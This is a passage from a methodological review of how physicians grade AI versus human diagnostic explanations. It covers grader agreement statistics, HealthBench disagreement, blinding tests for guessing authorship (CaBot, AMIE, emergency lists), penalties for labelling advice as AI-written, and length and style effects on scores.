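| *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, relevance | 0.653 | 4 | 0.32 |
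| *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, "justifiable" | −0.088 | 4 | about 0 |
| Ajmal M. and colleagues, all items | 0.802 | 1 or 2 | 0.67 to 0.80 |

The last row has a range because the researchers don't specify whether the ICC applies to one grader or to a pair. In either case, their graders agreed with each other far more than the diabetes specialists did. They went through a structured calibration phase before grading, and they scored seven items, each with five fixed levels defined in writing. A wrong diagnosis, for example, scored 0 for diagnostic precision. The diabetes specialists used a general scale from "very poor" to "excellent".

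The choice of texts probably affects agreement as much as the graders' training does. Ajmal M. and colleagues removed clues from the cases step by step, so the answers ranged from fully correct to plainly wrong. Graders agree more easily when texts differ that much, and the variation between texts also raises the ICC directly. If the same four graders had scored 80 competent answers of similar quality, their ICC would probably have been much lower.

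A gap between sources can have the same effect. In the audiology study, the AI's average score was 1.35 points above the human average, while scores within each source varied much less. If the reported ICC pools both sources, as it seems to, that gap alone would produce a two-rater ICC of about 0.6. Most of the reported 0.73 could therefore reflect the raters' shared view that the AI was better, and only the remainder would show that they could distinguish between consultations from the same source.

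In the traditional-medicine study, the experts agreed more on the AI models' output than on the doctors'. For prescriptions, the averaged ICC was 0.903 for the models and 0.668 for the doctors. The AI group pooled several models, so differences in quality between them may have raised its ICC.

In the wearables study, agreement on whether a summary was "justifiable", the item closest to clinical reasoning, was indistinguishable from zero, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to grade reasoning. The researchers attribute the low agreement to physicians' "uniquely stringent, individualized thresholds". That fits poorly, because the form of ICC they used normally ignores differences in overall strictness. More likely, the four physicians disagreed about which summaries were justified, or they gave nearly every summary the same mark.

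### What drives disagreement in HealthBench

Most of these studies involve only a handful of graders, too few to show where disagreement comes from. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses far more data. HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in which physicians decide whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. The paper's findings apply only loosely to diagnostic explanations, because most of the conversations are not diagnostic rationales and the physicians answer only yes or no.

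The dataset holds 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were positive, random judgements at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time, so the observed agreement of 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in marks into three parts:

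| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Strict and lenient graders account for little of the disagreement (first row). Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being graded matters more. It explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method, mainly because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

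The 81.8% residual can include real differences between cases as well as noise in physicians' judgement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. If one reply clearly meets a criterion, another clearly fails it, and both graders of each reply recognise this, the difference between the two replies still ends up in the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas, however, interpret the residual as two kinds of noise: a physician's particular reaction to a particular case, and inconsistency from one occasion to the next.

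The disagreement rate allows a rough correction to the 81.8% residual. For yes-or-no marks from two graders, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement between graders of the same case makes up about 60% of the variation in marks, which is still the largest part but well below 81.8%. Roughly 20 points of the residual are differences between cases that the graders agreed on.

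#### Borderline replies and missing context

Physicians disagreed most about middling replies. They split on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all marks were positive, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. The fitted curve is an inverted U, with disagreement low for clearly good and clearly bad replies and highest between them. Some of this pattern arises because the researchers used the same marks to measure quality and disagreement, so a case on which two graders split has a 50% pass rate by definition. After the researchers corrected for most of this overlap, quality still explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

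Missing information had a clearer effect on agreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each conversation for part of the dataset. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% of those with missing context or ambiguous wording (odds ratio 2.55). They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that more information would not have settled the question. In a second set of labels, disagreement was 35.3% where the context was insufficient and 25.8% where it was adequate.

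Doctors can agree on how to grade answers to questions that medicine hasn't settled. They agree less when the case leaves out information they need, perhaps because each makes a different assumption about what's missing. If the same is true of diagnostic explanations, graders should agree more on tidy teaching cases than on real records with missing findings. The Bond scores from Brodeur and colleagues fit that pattern, although other differences between the two experiments could also explain it.

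Missing context accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and no other factor that Borgohain and Mariathas tested explained much more. They found no effect when physicians graded within their own specialty, though they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases assigned. A model that predicted disagreement from the texts' wording and length was only slightly better than guessing.

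Two features of the data make the remaining disagreement hard to explain fully. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so when they disagreed, there is no way to tell which of them held the unusual view. Some of the disagreement may also come from physicians who would grade the same explanation differently a second time, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how often this happens. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

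#### Reply length

Physicians did not disagree significantly more about longer replies than about shorter ones (p = 0.34). This analysis did not test whether longer replies received higher marks. If every physician graded long replies slightly more generously, marks would rise with length while disagreement stayed the same.

### A preference that all graders share

The same problem applies to polish, confident wording, or anything else that appeals to physicians in general, because any shared reaction counts as agreement in an ICC.

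Suppose a grader's score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality of the reasoning, a bonus for polished prose that every grader gives, and random error. The reliability of one grader is then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{reasoning}} + V_{\text{polish}}}{V_{\text{reasoning}} + V_{\text{polish}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose differences in reasoning contribute a variance of 1 to the scores and error contributes 2. If graders ignore polish, the ICC is 1/3. If they all reward polish, and this adds another 1 to the variance between texts, the ICC rises to 2/4, or 0.5. Agreement improves even though the scores have become a worse measure of reasoning.

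Adding graders would not remove the shared bonus for polish, because averaging reduces only random error. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 11 physicians' grades in the second situation would have a reliability of 0.92, but half of the variation they agreed on would still come from polish.

This limits what the checks in the audiology study can establish. Li and colleagues found that all four raters scored the AI higher on average. In 107 of the 115 pairs where the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI's consultation scored higher. When the researchers left out each rater in turn, the AI's average lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points. These checks rule out that one eccentric rater produced the result, but they would have come out the same way if all four raters had simply liked the AI's well-rehearsed consultation style.

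Graders can share a preference even when their agreement is low. The diabetes specialists disagreed about most individual answers but still favoured the AI's by a wide margin. To separate the effects of style and content, researchers have to change an explanation's style while keeping its medical content fixed, or check the content against something other than the graders' opinion.

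## Whether blinded physicians can tell who wrote the explanation

Leaving the author's name off an explanation hides the author only if graders can't work it out from the text. Researchers can test this by asking graders to guess whether a doctor or a model wrote each text. Researchers in three recent studies did this, and all took the guesses as a sign that physicians could not reliably identify the source. The results largely support that interpretation in one study, but its graders saw only lists of diagnoses, not explanations. In the other two, graders could apparently tell the texts apart, although in one they mostly attributed the doctors' texts to the model and the model's texts to doctors.

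### Lists of diagnoses from emergency patients

In the emergency-department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, two attendings scored differential diagnoses from o1, GPT-4o and two physicians, and marked the source of each as "human", "AI" or "can't tell". One attending identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. The other was correct for 3.1% and answered "can't tell" for 94.4%. The researchers concluded that the blinding was successful.

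It is easy to misread 15.2% as meaning that A guessed and was wrong 85% of the time. In fact A hardly ever guessed wrong. Right answers and "can't tell" together make up 98.8% of A's answers, which leaves 1.2% for wrong guesses. The accuracy of the guesses that each grader actually made is therefore

$$\text{A: } \frac{15.2}{15.2 + 1.2} \approx 93\% \qquad \text{B: } \frac{3.1}{3.1 + 2.5} \approx 55\%$$

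With 76 patients, three stages and four sources, there were 912 lists. The published percentages match these whole numbers:

| Grader | Right | Wrong | Can't tell | Right among guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 139 | 11 | 762 | 93% |
| B | 28 | 23 | 861 | 55% |

The 15.2% in the published sentence also cannot be A's accuracy among guesses only, because A made 150 guesses and no whole number of right answers out of 150 comes to 15.2%.

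Half of the lists came from models, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Physician B was right about that often. Physician A clearly recognised some of the lists, but only about 15% of them.

The preprint gives different figures for B, who reportedly answered "can't tell" for 84.6% of lists and was right for 2.7%. If those figures were correct, more than four in five of B's guesses would have been wrong. The 84.6% is probably a misprint for 94.6%, which is close to the figure in the final paper.

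According to the preprint, the researchers turned the answers into uniform lists of at most five diagnoses. Software extracted the name of each diagnosis from the original text, and a language model then spelled out abbreviations, changing "PE" to "pulmonary embolism", for example. An emergency physician on the team compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found that 99 had kept their meaning. The procedure had turned the other differential into a list of follow-up tests, and the team disguised that one by hand.

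The experiment is good evidence that physicians seldom recognise an AI from a handful of disease names, but it can't show whether they would recognise an AI's explanation. Even the names gave A some clues. One may have been the number of diagnoses, since a model's long list, capped at five, would still be longer than a doctor's list of two. Another may have been how specific the names were.

Whether A's 139 correct guesses could have affected the comparison depends on which lists they were about. Each source contributed 228 lists. A would have recognised about 35 from each if the correct guesses were spread evenly, but could have recognised more than half of o1's if they were mostly about o1. At triage, o1 led the better of the two physicians by nine patients out of 76, so bias in a modest number of lists could matter. However, B would have had to accept A's biased scores, because the two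 graders settled disagreements by discussion. Repeating the comparison without the lists that A recognised would be a simple check.

Both graders also co-wrote the study. They had no obvious way to favour o1 on a list whose source they couldn't identify, but they knew why they were asked about the source. If they wanted the blinding to hold, they may have been reluctant to say they could tell, and an outside grader might have guessed more often.

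### CaBot and the teaching conferences

Buckley and colleagues tested full written explanations using Dr. CaBot, an AI system they built to write discussions for clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), which are published teaching cases. For this test, the system ran on OpenAI's o3 model. It received the opening presentation of a case and could search a database of clinical abstracts up to 25 times for evidence to cite.

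The developers designed CaBot to write like the human experts. For each new case, the system looked up the two most similar published cases and gave the model their "Differential Diagnosis" sections, with instructions to reproduce the style. In the prompts, the developers also discouraged bullet points and told the model to leave out introductions and closing sections such as "Synthesis", which the published discussions don't have. They then used physicians' feedback on nine other cases to bring the system closer to an expert discussant.

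Five internal medicine physicians, two attendings and three residents, then read pairs of discussions of the same case, one by CaBot and one by the expert from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in random order. They had to decide which was the AI's. The researchers had left out cases in which the expert already knew the diagnosis, had treated the patient, or used figures, tables or information missing from the presentation. The physicians made 31 comparisons across 27 cases, because two physicians read the same pair for four of the cases.

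They identified the source of 16 of the 62 texts, or 26%. The researchers counted one "unsure" case as wrong.

#### Thirty-one decisions

The physicians made only 31 decisions about the 62 texts, because each pair had one text by CaBot and one by the expert. Labeling one text determined the label of the other, so both labels were right or both were wrong. The 16 correct labels therefore come from eight pairs. Of the other 23 pairs, the physicians mislabeled 22 and were unsure about one.

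Buckley and colleagues treat the 62 labels as separate answers, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Their 95% confidence interval is 17% to 38%. The same method applied to 8 of 31 gives 14% to 43%, which is still below 50%.

If the physicians had been tossing a coin for each pair, the probability of a result at least this far from half would have been

$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{31}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{31} \approx 0.011$$

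Leaving out the unsure pair gives 0.016. The same calculation on 62 supposedly independent labels gives about 0.0002.

Even the p-value of 0.011 assumes that the 31 decisions were independent, which is doubtful because only five people made them. A physician who thinks long sentences are a sign of AI will probably apply that idea to every pair, and can then be wrong six times for the same reason. If the correlation between one physician's decisions were a modest 0.2, a rough correction would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The result is suggestive, but a repeat with more physicians could well give a result closer to 50%.

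#### Wrong more often than chance

Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians were unable to distinguish CaBot's discussions from the originals. If that were so, the physicians should have been wrong in about 15 or 16 of the 31 pairs by guessing. They were wrong in 22, so the texts must have differed in some way that they noticed but misinterpreted.

The physicians gave reasons for their guesses. In the one pair of comments that the paper quotes, a physician thought that CaBot's text had "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history", while the expert's had "AI speech patterns". CaBot's developers had removed the bullet points and summaries that many readers associate with chatbots. Expert discussions in medical journals are orderly, formal and carefully edited, which may now make them seem machine-written to some readers.

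But "well reasoned" and "very relevant to history" are judgements of quality, so this physician seems to have assumed that the better text was the human one. If the others thought the same way, their guesses were partly quality ratings. CaBot's low detection rate and its high marks would then reflect the same judgement, and the physicians' ideas about AI writing style would have had little effect on their guesses. A single quoted comment can't show how common this was.

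#### Ratings given after the guess

For 22 of the pairs, the physicians also rated each text from 1 to 5 on the differential, its justification, the citations and learner engagement. CaBot's texts scored higher on all four.

The physicians appear to have guessed the source of each explanation before giving these ratings. Most of them named a source, usually attributing CaBot's text to the expert. Physicians who trust human experts more than chatbots could then have rated CaBot higher and the real expert lower, while those impressed by AI could have done the opposite. Blinding hides the true source from graders, but they can still form a belief about it, and asking them to guess makes them do so.

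CaBot's higher ratings are hard to interpret. The physicians may have preferred its reasoning and therefore assumed a human wrote the text, or they may have assumed a human wrote it and therefore rated it higher. Collecting the ratings before asking about authorship would have made the second possibility much less likely. Comparing ratings between pairs where physicians guessed authorship correctly and pairs where they guessed wrong could also help, but there were at most eight correct pairs, so the comparison would be very imprecise. It would also be hard to tell the two possibilities apart this way, because in either case physicians would give higher marks to whichever text they thought was human.

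### Rewriting doctors' plans to sound like AI

CaBot's developers made AI text resemble human text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) instead made the human text resemble AI text. Peter Brodeur was a lead author of both this clinic study and the emergency experiment.

In the clinic study, patients with an urgent-care appointment at BIDMC first had a text conversation with AMIE, the Google system from the eye-case study, and then saw a primary care clinician. For the 98 patients who completed both steps, the researchers took the clinician's differential diagnosis and plan from the medical record and compared them with AMIE's. Three internists from a panel of eight rated each case without knowing which diagnosis and plan were AMIE's.

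AMIE's lists of diagnoses tended to be longer, so the researchers cut the longer list in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general-purpose Google model that AMIE ran on for about the first half of the study, rewrite both plans to sound like a chatbot. Every rewritten plan had the same three headings, for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, each with exactly two steps of 10 to 20 words, phrased as recommendations. These edits removed most differences in length, layout and tone, and were the most thorough control for style in the three studies.

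Rewriting can also change the content. The prompt told the model not to add or remove anything, but the model can't follow that instruction when it has to fit a plan with five tests into two short steps, or fill two steps from a plan with no follow-up. In a check of 30 rewritten outputs from each source, reviewers flagged one clinically significant addition and two clinically significant changes in AMIE's outputs, and none in the clinicians'. That rate is fairly low, although the check was small.

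Cutting the lists probably did more harm. AMIE's full list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients, but in 15 of those cases the diagnosis came fourth or lower. If the clinician had listed only three possibilities in one of those 15 cases, the raters never saw AMIE's correct answer, even though one of the items they scored was whether the differential included the correct diagnosis.

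#### How well the raters guessed

Despite all this, the raters often knew which output was AMIE's. They offered a guess in 84% of cases, and in 59% of all cases they guessed and were right. The researchers describe this as "only 59%" and recommend their blinding method for future trials. But the 59% includes the cases without a guess in its denominator, so 50% is the wrong yardstick for it. In whole numbers, the raters were right in 58 cases, wrong in 24 and made no guess in 16. They were therefore right in 58 of 82 guesses:

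$$\frac{58}{58 + 24} \approx 71\%$$

Random guessing would produce a result as far from 50% as 71% only about twice in 10,000 tries. As with CaBot, the real uncertainty is greater because a few raters each judged many cases. The 71% may also describe the three raters' combined answer on each case, since the researchers combined their other ratings that way. A majority of three is usually right more often than any one of them, so individual raters may have been right less than 71% of the time.

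With layout and length nearly equal, the raters probably used medical content to guess who wrote each plan. The clinicians had examined the patient and could read the full record, whereas AMIE had only the conversation. A plan that depends on an examination finding shows that a clinician wrote it, whatever the style. A plan with several tests that a doctor would consider excessive might point to AMIE, and the raters did score AMIE's plans lower for practicality and cost-effectiveness. Rewriting cannot remove these clues without changing what the raters are supposed to judge.

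The raters saw no significant difference in the quality of the differentials. They called them equally good for 67 patients, preferred the clinician's for 18 and preferred AMIE's for 13. AMIE did much better in the eye-case study, where the researchers had its answers rewritten as prose but did not make them the same length as the human ones. AMIE may have done worse here because its style had been removed, but the clinicians' extra information could explain the difference just as well, particularly as they also had the transcript of AMIE's conversation with the patient.

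### Scoring a guessing test

The three studies' results are hard to compare. The CaBot physicians had to label both texts in a pair (forced choice), so chance performance was 50%. The emergency graders could answer "can't tell", so a low percentage of right answers might mean that they were fooled or that they were cautious.

Clinical trials have the same difficulty when researchers ask patients whether they think they received the drug or the placebo. Bang's blinding index, a common solution, counts right answers, subtracts wrong ones and divides by all answers:

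$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong} + \text{can't tell}}$$

The index runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Random guessing would produce 0 on average. If graders were forced to choose and tossed a coin whenever they couldn't tell, they would be right in (1 + index) / 2 of cases.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Can't tell or no guess | Index | Forced-choice equivalent |
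|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency lists, grader A | 139 | 11 | 762 | 0.14 | 57% |
| Emergency lists, grader B | 28 | 23 | 861 | 0.01 | 50% |
| CaBot discussions, pairs | 8 | 22 | 1 | −0.45 | 27% |
| AMIE clinic study, cases | 58 | 24 | 16 | 0.35 | 67% |

By this measure, readers had trouble telling who wrote the emergency lists but not who wrote the other texts. The comparison is rough because the emergency graders judged one list at a time. Readers who see two texts side by side have an easier task, since they may notice a difference they would miss in either text alone.

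Researchers normally calculate Bang's index separately for each group, here the AI texts and the human texts. If a grader answers "AI" every time, the index is 1 for the AI texts and −1 for the human texts. With equal numbers of each, the pooled index is zero, which looks like perfect blinding. This can't happen when graders have to label one text in each pair as AI and the other as human. It could happen with the emergency lists, so the pooled figures above for those lists can't distinguish a general tendency to answer "AI" from real uncertainty.

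The index also counts every "can't tell" as having no idea, though some people choose it whenever they are less than certain. Suppose A had a weak hunch about the other 762 lists and would have been right on 55% of them if pressed. A's overall accuracy would then have been 61% instead of 57%. The gap between A and B may likewise come from B's caution rather than a difference in what they noticed. Asking for a best guess and a confidence rating after every "can't tell" would capture such hunches.

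A small test can't show that blinding worked, even if the result is close to chance. If the physicians in the CaBot study had correctly identified the AI in 16 of 31 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 35% to 68%. That range would be compatible both with physicians who can't tell at all and with physicians who can identify the AI in two-thirds of pairs.

### How style can affect a rating without revealing the author

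If graders in a large test guessed the author correctly exactly 50% of the time, that would show they couldn't identify the author. Style could still have influenced their ratings, because graders can like a text without guessing who wrote it.

A grader might assume that two residents wrote the invented explanations of the man with chest pain and still give the long one a higher mark for its tidy summary and ranked alternatives. If AI explanations tend to have more of these features, they will get higher marks even from graders who never think about AI. Unless graders also associate these features with AI, their guesses about authorship would stay at chance and the guessing test would not detect the effect.

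Making the AI imitate human experts doesn't solve the problem either. CaBot's prompts controlled obvious features such as bullet points and section headings, but they did not match its text to the expert's in readability or number of citations. The physicians' answers suggest that some noticeable difference remained when they gave their ratings. CaBot also used the two sample discussions as examples of both expert reasoning and style, so imitating them may have improved its content too.

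Successful guesses don't prove that the ratings were biased. A grader can recognise an AI's work and still mark it fairly. Graders may also recognise it by the qualities they are supposed to reward or penalise, as the raters in the clinic study may have done with impractical plans. In that case, the guess results from an honest judgement of the content.

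## What changes when graders are told the source

A label penalty is a drop in a text's score when graders believe an AI wrote it. Radiologists showed this penalty in a 2021 experiment, but physicians in a 2023 experiment rated AI-labelled advice higher. In a 2026 study, the stated source made almost no difference to ratings by internal medicine faculty.

### The same text under two labels

A researcher could send the short explanation of the invented chest-pain case to 400 physicians, telling a random half that a senior doctor wrote it and the other half that a chatbot did. Both groups read the same words, so reasoning, length and polish can't explain a difference in their scores. Random assignment also makes the groups similar, on average, in how strictly they grade and how much they like AI. Any gap between their average scores therefore comes from the label or from chance.

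Testing the label on one text isn't enough, because its effect may vary from text to text. Graders might see a doubtful inference as a slip if they think a doctor wrote it, but as a typical AI error if they think a chatbot did. A fuller design therefore uses both human-written and AI-written texts and tests each under both labels. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) used this design with lay readers, who rated how much they trusted health information.

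| Who wrote the text | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 | −0.14 |

The AI label lowered trust by a similar amount for both kinds of text (p = 0.71 for the difference). The real author had a larger effect than the label. When the label was the same, readers' trust ratings were 0.22 to 0.25 points higher for the model's text.

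With truthful labels, the model's text would have led by only 0.11 points, 3.78 to 3.67. The labels would have hidden about half of its advantage with these readers. A study that compares truthfully labeled AI and human explanations therefore measures the combined effect of the text and the label, which can change ratings in opposite directions.

Comparing blinded with unblinded ratings can also isolate the label's effect if researchers randomly choose which graders see the author's name and change nothing else, although blinded graders may still guess the author. More often, the two sets of ratings come from separate rounds with different texts or graders, so the label is only one of several possible reasons for a difference.

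### Blinded and unblinded answers to medical dilemmas

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2026), Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues had five physicians at an Israeli teaching hospital rate answers to difficult questions about managing their own patients. The answers were therefore not strictly diagnostic explanations.

In the unblinded stage, each physician put five dilemmas to each of three AI systems (GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, which was built for healthcare). They could ask each system up to ten questions per dilemma before rating its final answer. This produced 75 ratings, all of AI answers.

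In the blinded stage, the same physicians each submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each one. Trained researchers had obtained three of the answers from the same AI systems. A human researcher had written the fourth after searching the literature by hand, without using a language model. The physicians knew that a human had written one of the four answers, but not which one.

The main comparison was between the two sets of 75 AI answers, which differed in much more than the physicians' knowledge of the source.

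| | Unblinded AI answers | Blinded AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who questioned the AI | The physician | A trained researcher |
| Dilemmas | 25 | 25 new ones |
| Editing | None | Similar layout, length and style |
| Sources cited per answer | About 3 | About 15 |
| Existing sources that were relevant | 99% | 86% |
| Human answer to the same dilemma | No | Yes |

One figure caption describes the dilemmas as the same in both stages, but the methods and the limitations both describe two different sets.

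The median overall score was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90), but knowing about the AI could still have affected the scores. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had expected physicians to be more satisfied with answers they had obtained themselves. If the physicians were, and also marked answers down for coming from an AI, the two effects could have cancelled each other out.

The paper reaches the suitably narrow conclusion that physicians did not prefer the information they had generated themselves with an AI. The abstract is less carefully worded, stating that physicians did not favour "information generated by LLMs over externally provided responses", even though AI systems generated the answers on both sides of the main comparison.

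The study was also too small to reliably detect a modest penalty. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, whereas the AI label's effect on the lay readers' trust was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

#### Human and AI answers in the blinded stage

The blinded stage allows a cleaner comparison, between 25 human answers and 75 AI answers to the same dilemmas. The human answers did slightly better on three of the eight items.

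| What the physicians rated | Human: median (middle half) | AI: median (middle half) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable for complex questions | 4 (4–5) | 4 (4–4) | 0.042 |
| Included new information | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 0.034 |
| Presented clearly | 4 (4–5) | 4 (4–4) | 0.010 |
| Overall | 4.0 (3.5–5.0) | 4.0 (3.5–4.0) | 0.10 |

For reliability and clarity, the medians are equal, but the human answers more often earned a 5. The evidence for a real difference is weak. With eight items tested, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, and none of the three p-values is that low. They were also calculated as if the ratings were independent, although only five people gave them. Still, the human answers did not have a lower median on any item.

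The humans did much better here than in most of the comparisons where AI explanations outscored physicians'. Researchers trained in literature reviews, not busy doctors, wrote the human answers, which matched the AI's in length and style. Two of the AI systems, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024.

Several of the paper's authors worked for its sponsor, although a blinded researcher who had not collected the data analysed it. The clinical team at MedINT, a company that sells AI tools with human-centred checking, collaborated on the study. In its press release *Clinical Evidence is Growing Rapidly, and AI May Make It Even Harder* (2026), MedINT claims that language models "frequently miss critical clinical nuances". The ratings can't support that claim, because Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not assess clinical accuracy.

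This comparison can't show a label penalty either, because no physicians saw the same four answers with the authors' names attached.

### X-ray advice with a false label

Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the effect of source labels in an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Participants looked at chest X-rays from eight cases, each with a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system.

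Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the other physicians did not. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes the two opposite failures the study was looking for: physicians who distrust AI won't use it, and those who trust it blindly may make mistakes. The radiologists' lower ratings offered little protection, since wrong advice made diagnoses worse whichever label it carried.

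The label had the opposite effect in a 2023 experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Physicians again received diagnostic advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. All the advice in this experiment was correct, and some of the X-rays now came with a visual annotation. Physicians rated the advice higher when it was labeled as the AI's.

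These experiments tested advice about X-rays, which a physician can check against the image. Judging whether a long written rationale weighs ten findings properly takes more interpretation, so the grader's opinion of the author could have more influence. It could also have less, because the reasons in a longer explanation might give the grader a better basis for judgment than the author's name. We can't tell from the X-ray results which is more likely.

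### The size of the penalty among lay readers

Experiments with the public show more precisely how large a label penalty can be. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 lay readers saw the same medical advice attributed to a human, an AI, or a human working with AI.

Readers rated the human-labelled advice as more reliable than the AI-labelled advice, by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.13 to 0.43). If one reader from each group were picked at random, the reader shown the human label would give the higher reliability rating about 58% of the time. Readers also rated the human-labelled advice as more empathetic, by 0.27 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.42). The label had no detectable effect on how easy readers found the advice to understand.

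Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI scored 0.29 standard deviations lower for reliability than advice labelled as human, so any mention of AI seems to lower ratings, even when the label also credits a human. A second experiment showed the same pattern.

The stated source may affect how credible people find advice more than whether they think someone should follow it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, another experiment with lay readers, attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The attribution accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible readers found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it (both partial eta squared).

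### Consultation advice in 2026

The most recent result with physicians comes from a randomised study covered in an October news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). According to the report, internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from.

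Consultation advice, which a specialist gives a doctor about a particular patient, resembles a diagnostic explanation more than a comment on an X-ray does. The result is therefore more relevant to grading explanations than the earlier experiments are. The strength of this evidence against a penalty depends on the number of physicians and the margin of error.

The lay readers' penalty of 0.28 standard deviations gives a useful yardstick. If each physician rated one text, the number needed under each label for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of that size would be

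$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.28^2} \approx 200$$

If 50 physicians rated explanations under each label and the average ratings were equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.39 to 0.39 standard deviations. That range includes a penalty as large as the lay readers'. Having each physician rate several texts would narrow the interval, but by less than getting the same number of additional ratings from new physicians.

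### Has the penalty shrunk?

The physician experiments show no sign that doctors like the internal medicine faculty became less suspicious of AI between 2021 and 2026. The faculty were indifferent to the source in 2026, and the 2021 participants who most resemble them, the internal and emergency physicians, also didn't give lower ratings when told the source was AI. The suspicion found in 2021 came from other participants.

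The raters' expertise in the task explains the pattern at least as well as the dates of the studies. The radiologists rated advice about work they do every day. Physicians usually ask for a consultation because the question lies outside their own field, so the faculty in the 2026 study were probably closer in expertise to the non-radiologists. Specialists who read AI explanations in their own specialty might still rate them lower.

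The 2021 experiment found a significant penalty in one group but not in the other, which does not by itself establish that the groups differ. The second group could have had a smaller penalty that the experiment did not detect.

The reversal between 2021 and 2023 is better evidence of a change, since both experiments used X-rays. However, only the first included wrong advice. Physicians may forgive a colleague's mistake more readily than a machine's, in which case a penalty for the AI label would appear only when some of the advice was wrong. Comparing the label's effect on correct and incorrect advice within one experiment would test this. The label's meaning has also changed. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and a radiologist who read "AI" then would have thought of image-reading software.

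The penalty persisted among lay readers in the studies from 2024 and 2025. In 2025, clinicians also still rated physicians lower for using AI. In an experiment that Medical Economics (2025) describes, 276 clinicians read a short account of a physician managing an adult's diabetes. The versions differed only in whether and how the physician used AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* reports that clinicians thought a physician who relied mainly on AI was less skilled and gave worse care. Using AI only to verify a decision reduced the penalty, but the physician who did not use AI still got the best ratings.

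Those clinicians were judging a colleague rather than a text, and a physician could give an AI's explanation the highest rating while still thinking less of the doctor who relied on it.

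## Length and formatting in physicians' scores and preferences

Even blinded graders can see how long an explanation is and whether it uses headings, bullet points or bold type. In most studies that compared length with scores, longer answers scored higher. But the link ranged from very strong to absent, and in one study longer answers scored slightly lower. Few of the graded texts were diagnostic explanations, and some of the graders were not physicians.

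### Adding style to a preference model

The simplest estimate of a length effect is the correlation between word count and score. This correlation can be misleading. If the best AI model also writes the longest answers, length and score will rise together even if no grader cares about length.

When graders choose between two answers, researchers can partly correct for this with a Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, each AI model has a single strength, θ, and the log-odds that A's answer beats B's equal the difference between their strengths. A style-adjusted version adds a term for each feature of the text:

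$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + w_1x_{\text{length}} + w_2x_{\text{headers}} + w_3x_{\text{lists}} + w_4x_{\text{bold}} + w_5x_{\text{citations}}$$

Each $x$ is the difference between the two answers on that feature, and each $w$ is the weight that graders seem to give it. A computer finds the strengths and weights that together best fit all the votes. The strengths then estimate how often A would beat B if their answers matched on all five features.

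The weights come from how each model's writing varies from one question to the next. If model A beats model B more often on the questions where A uses more bold type, bold type gets a positive weight. The calculation can't isolate the effect of a feature that never varies, such as a summary at the end of every answer, so it counts that effect as part of the model's strength.

### Clinicians' votes in MedArena

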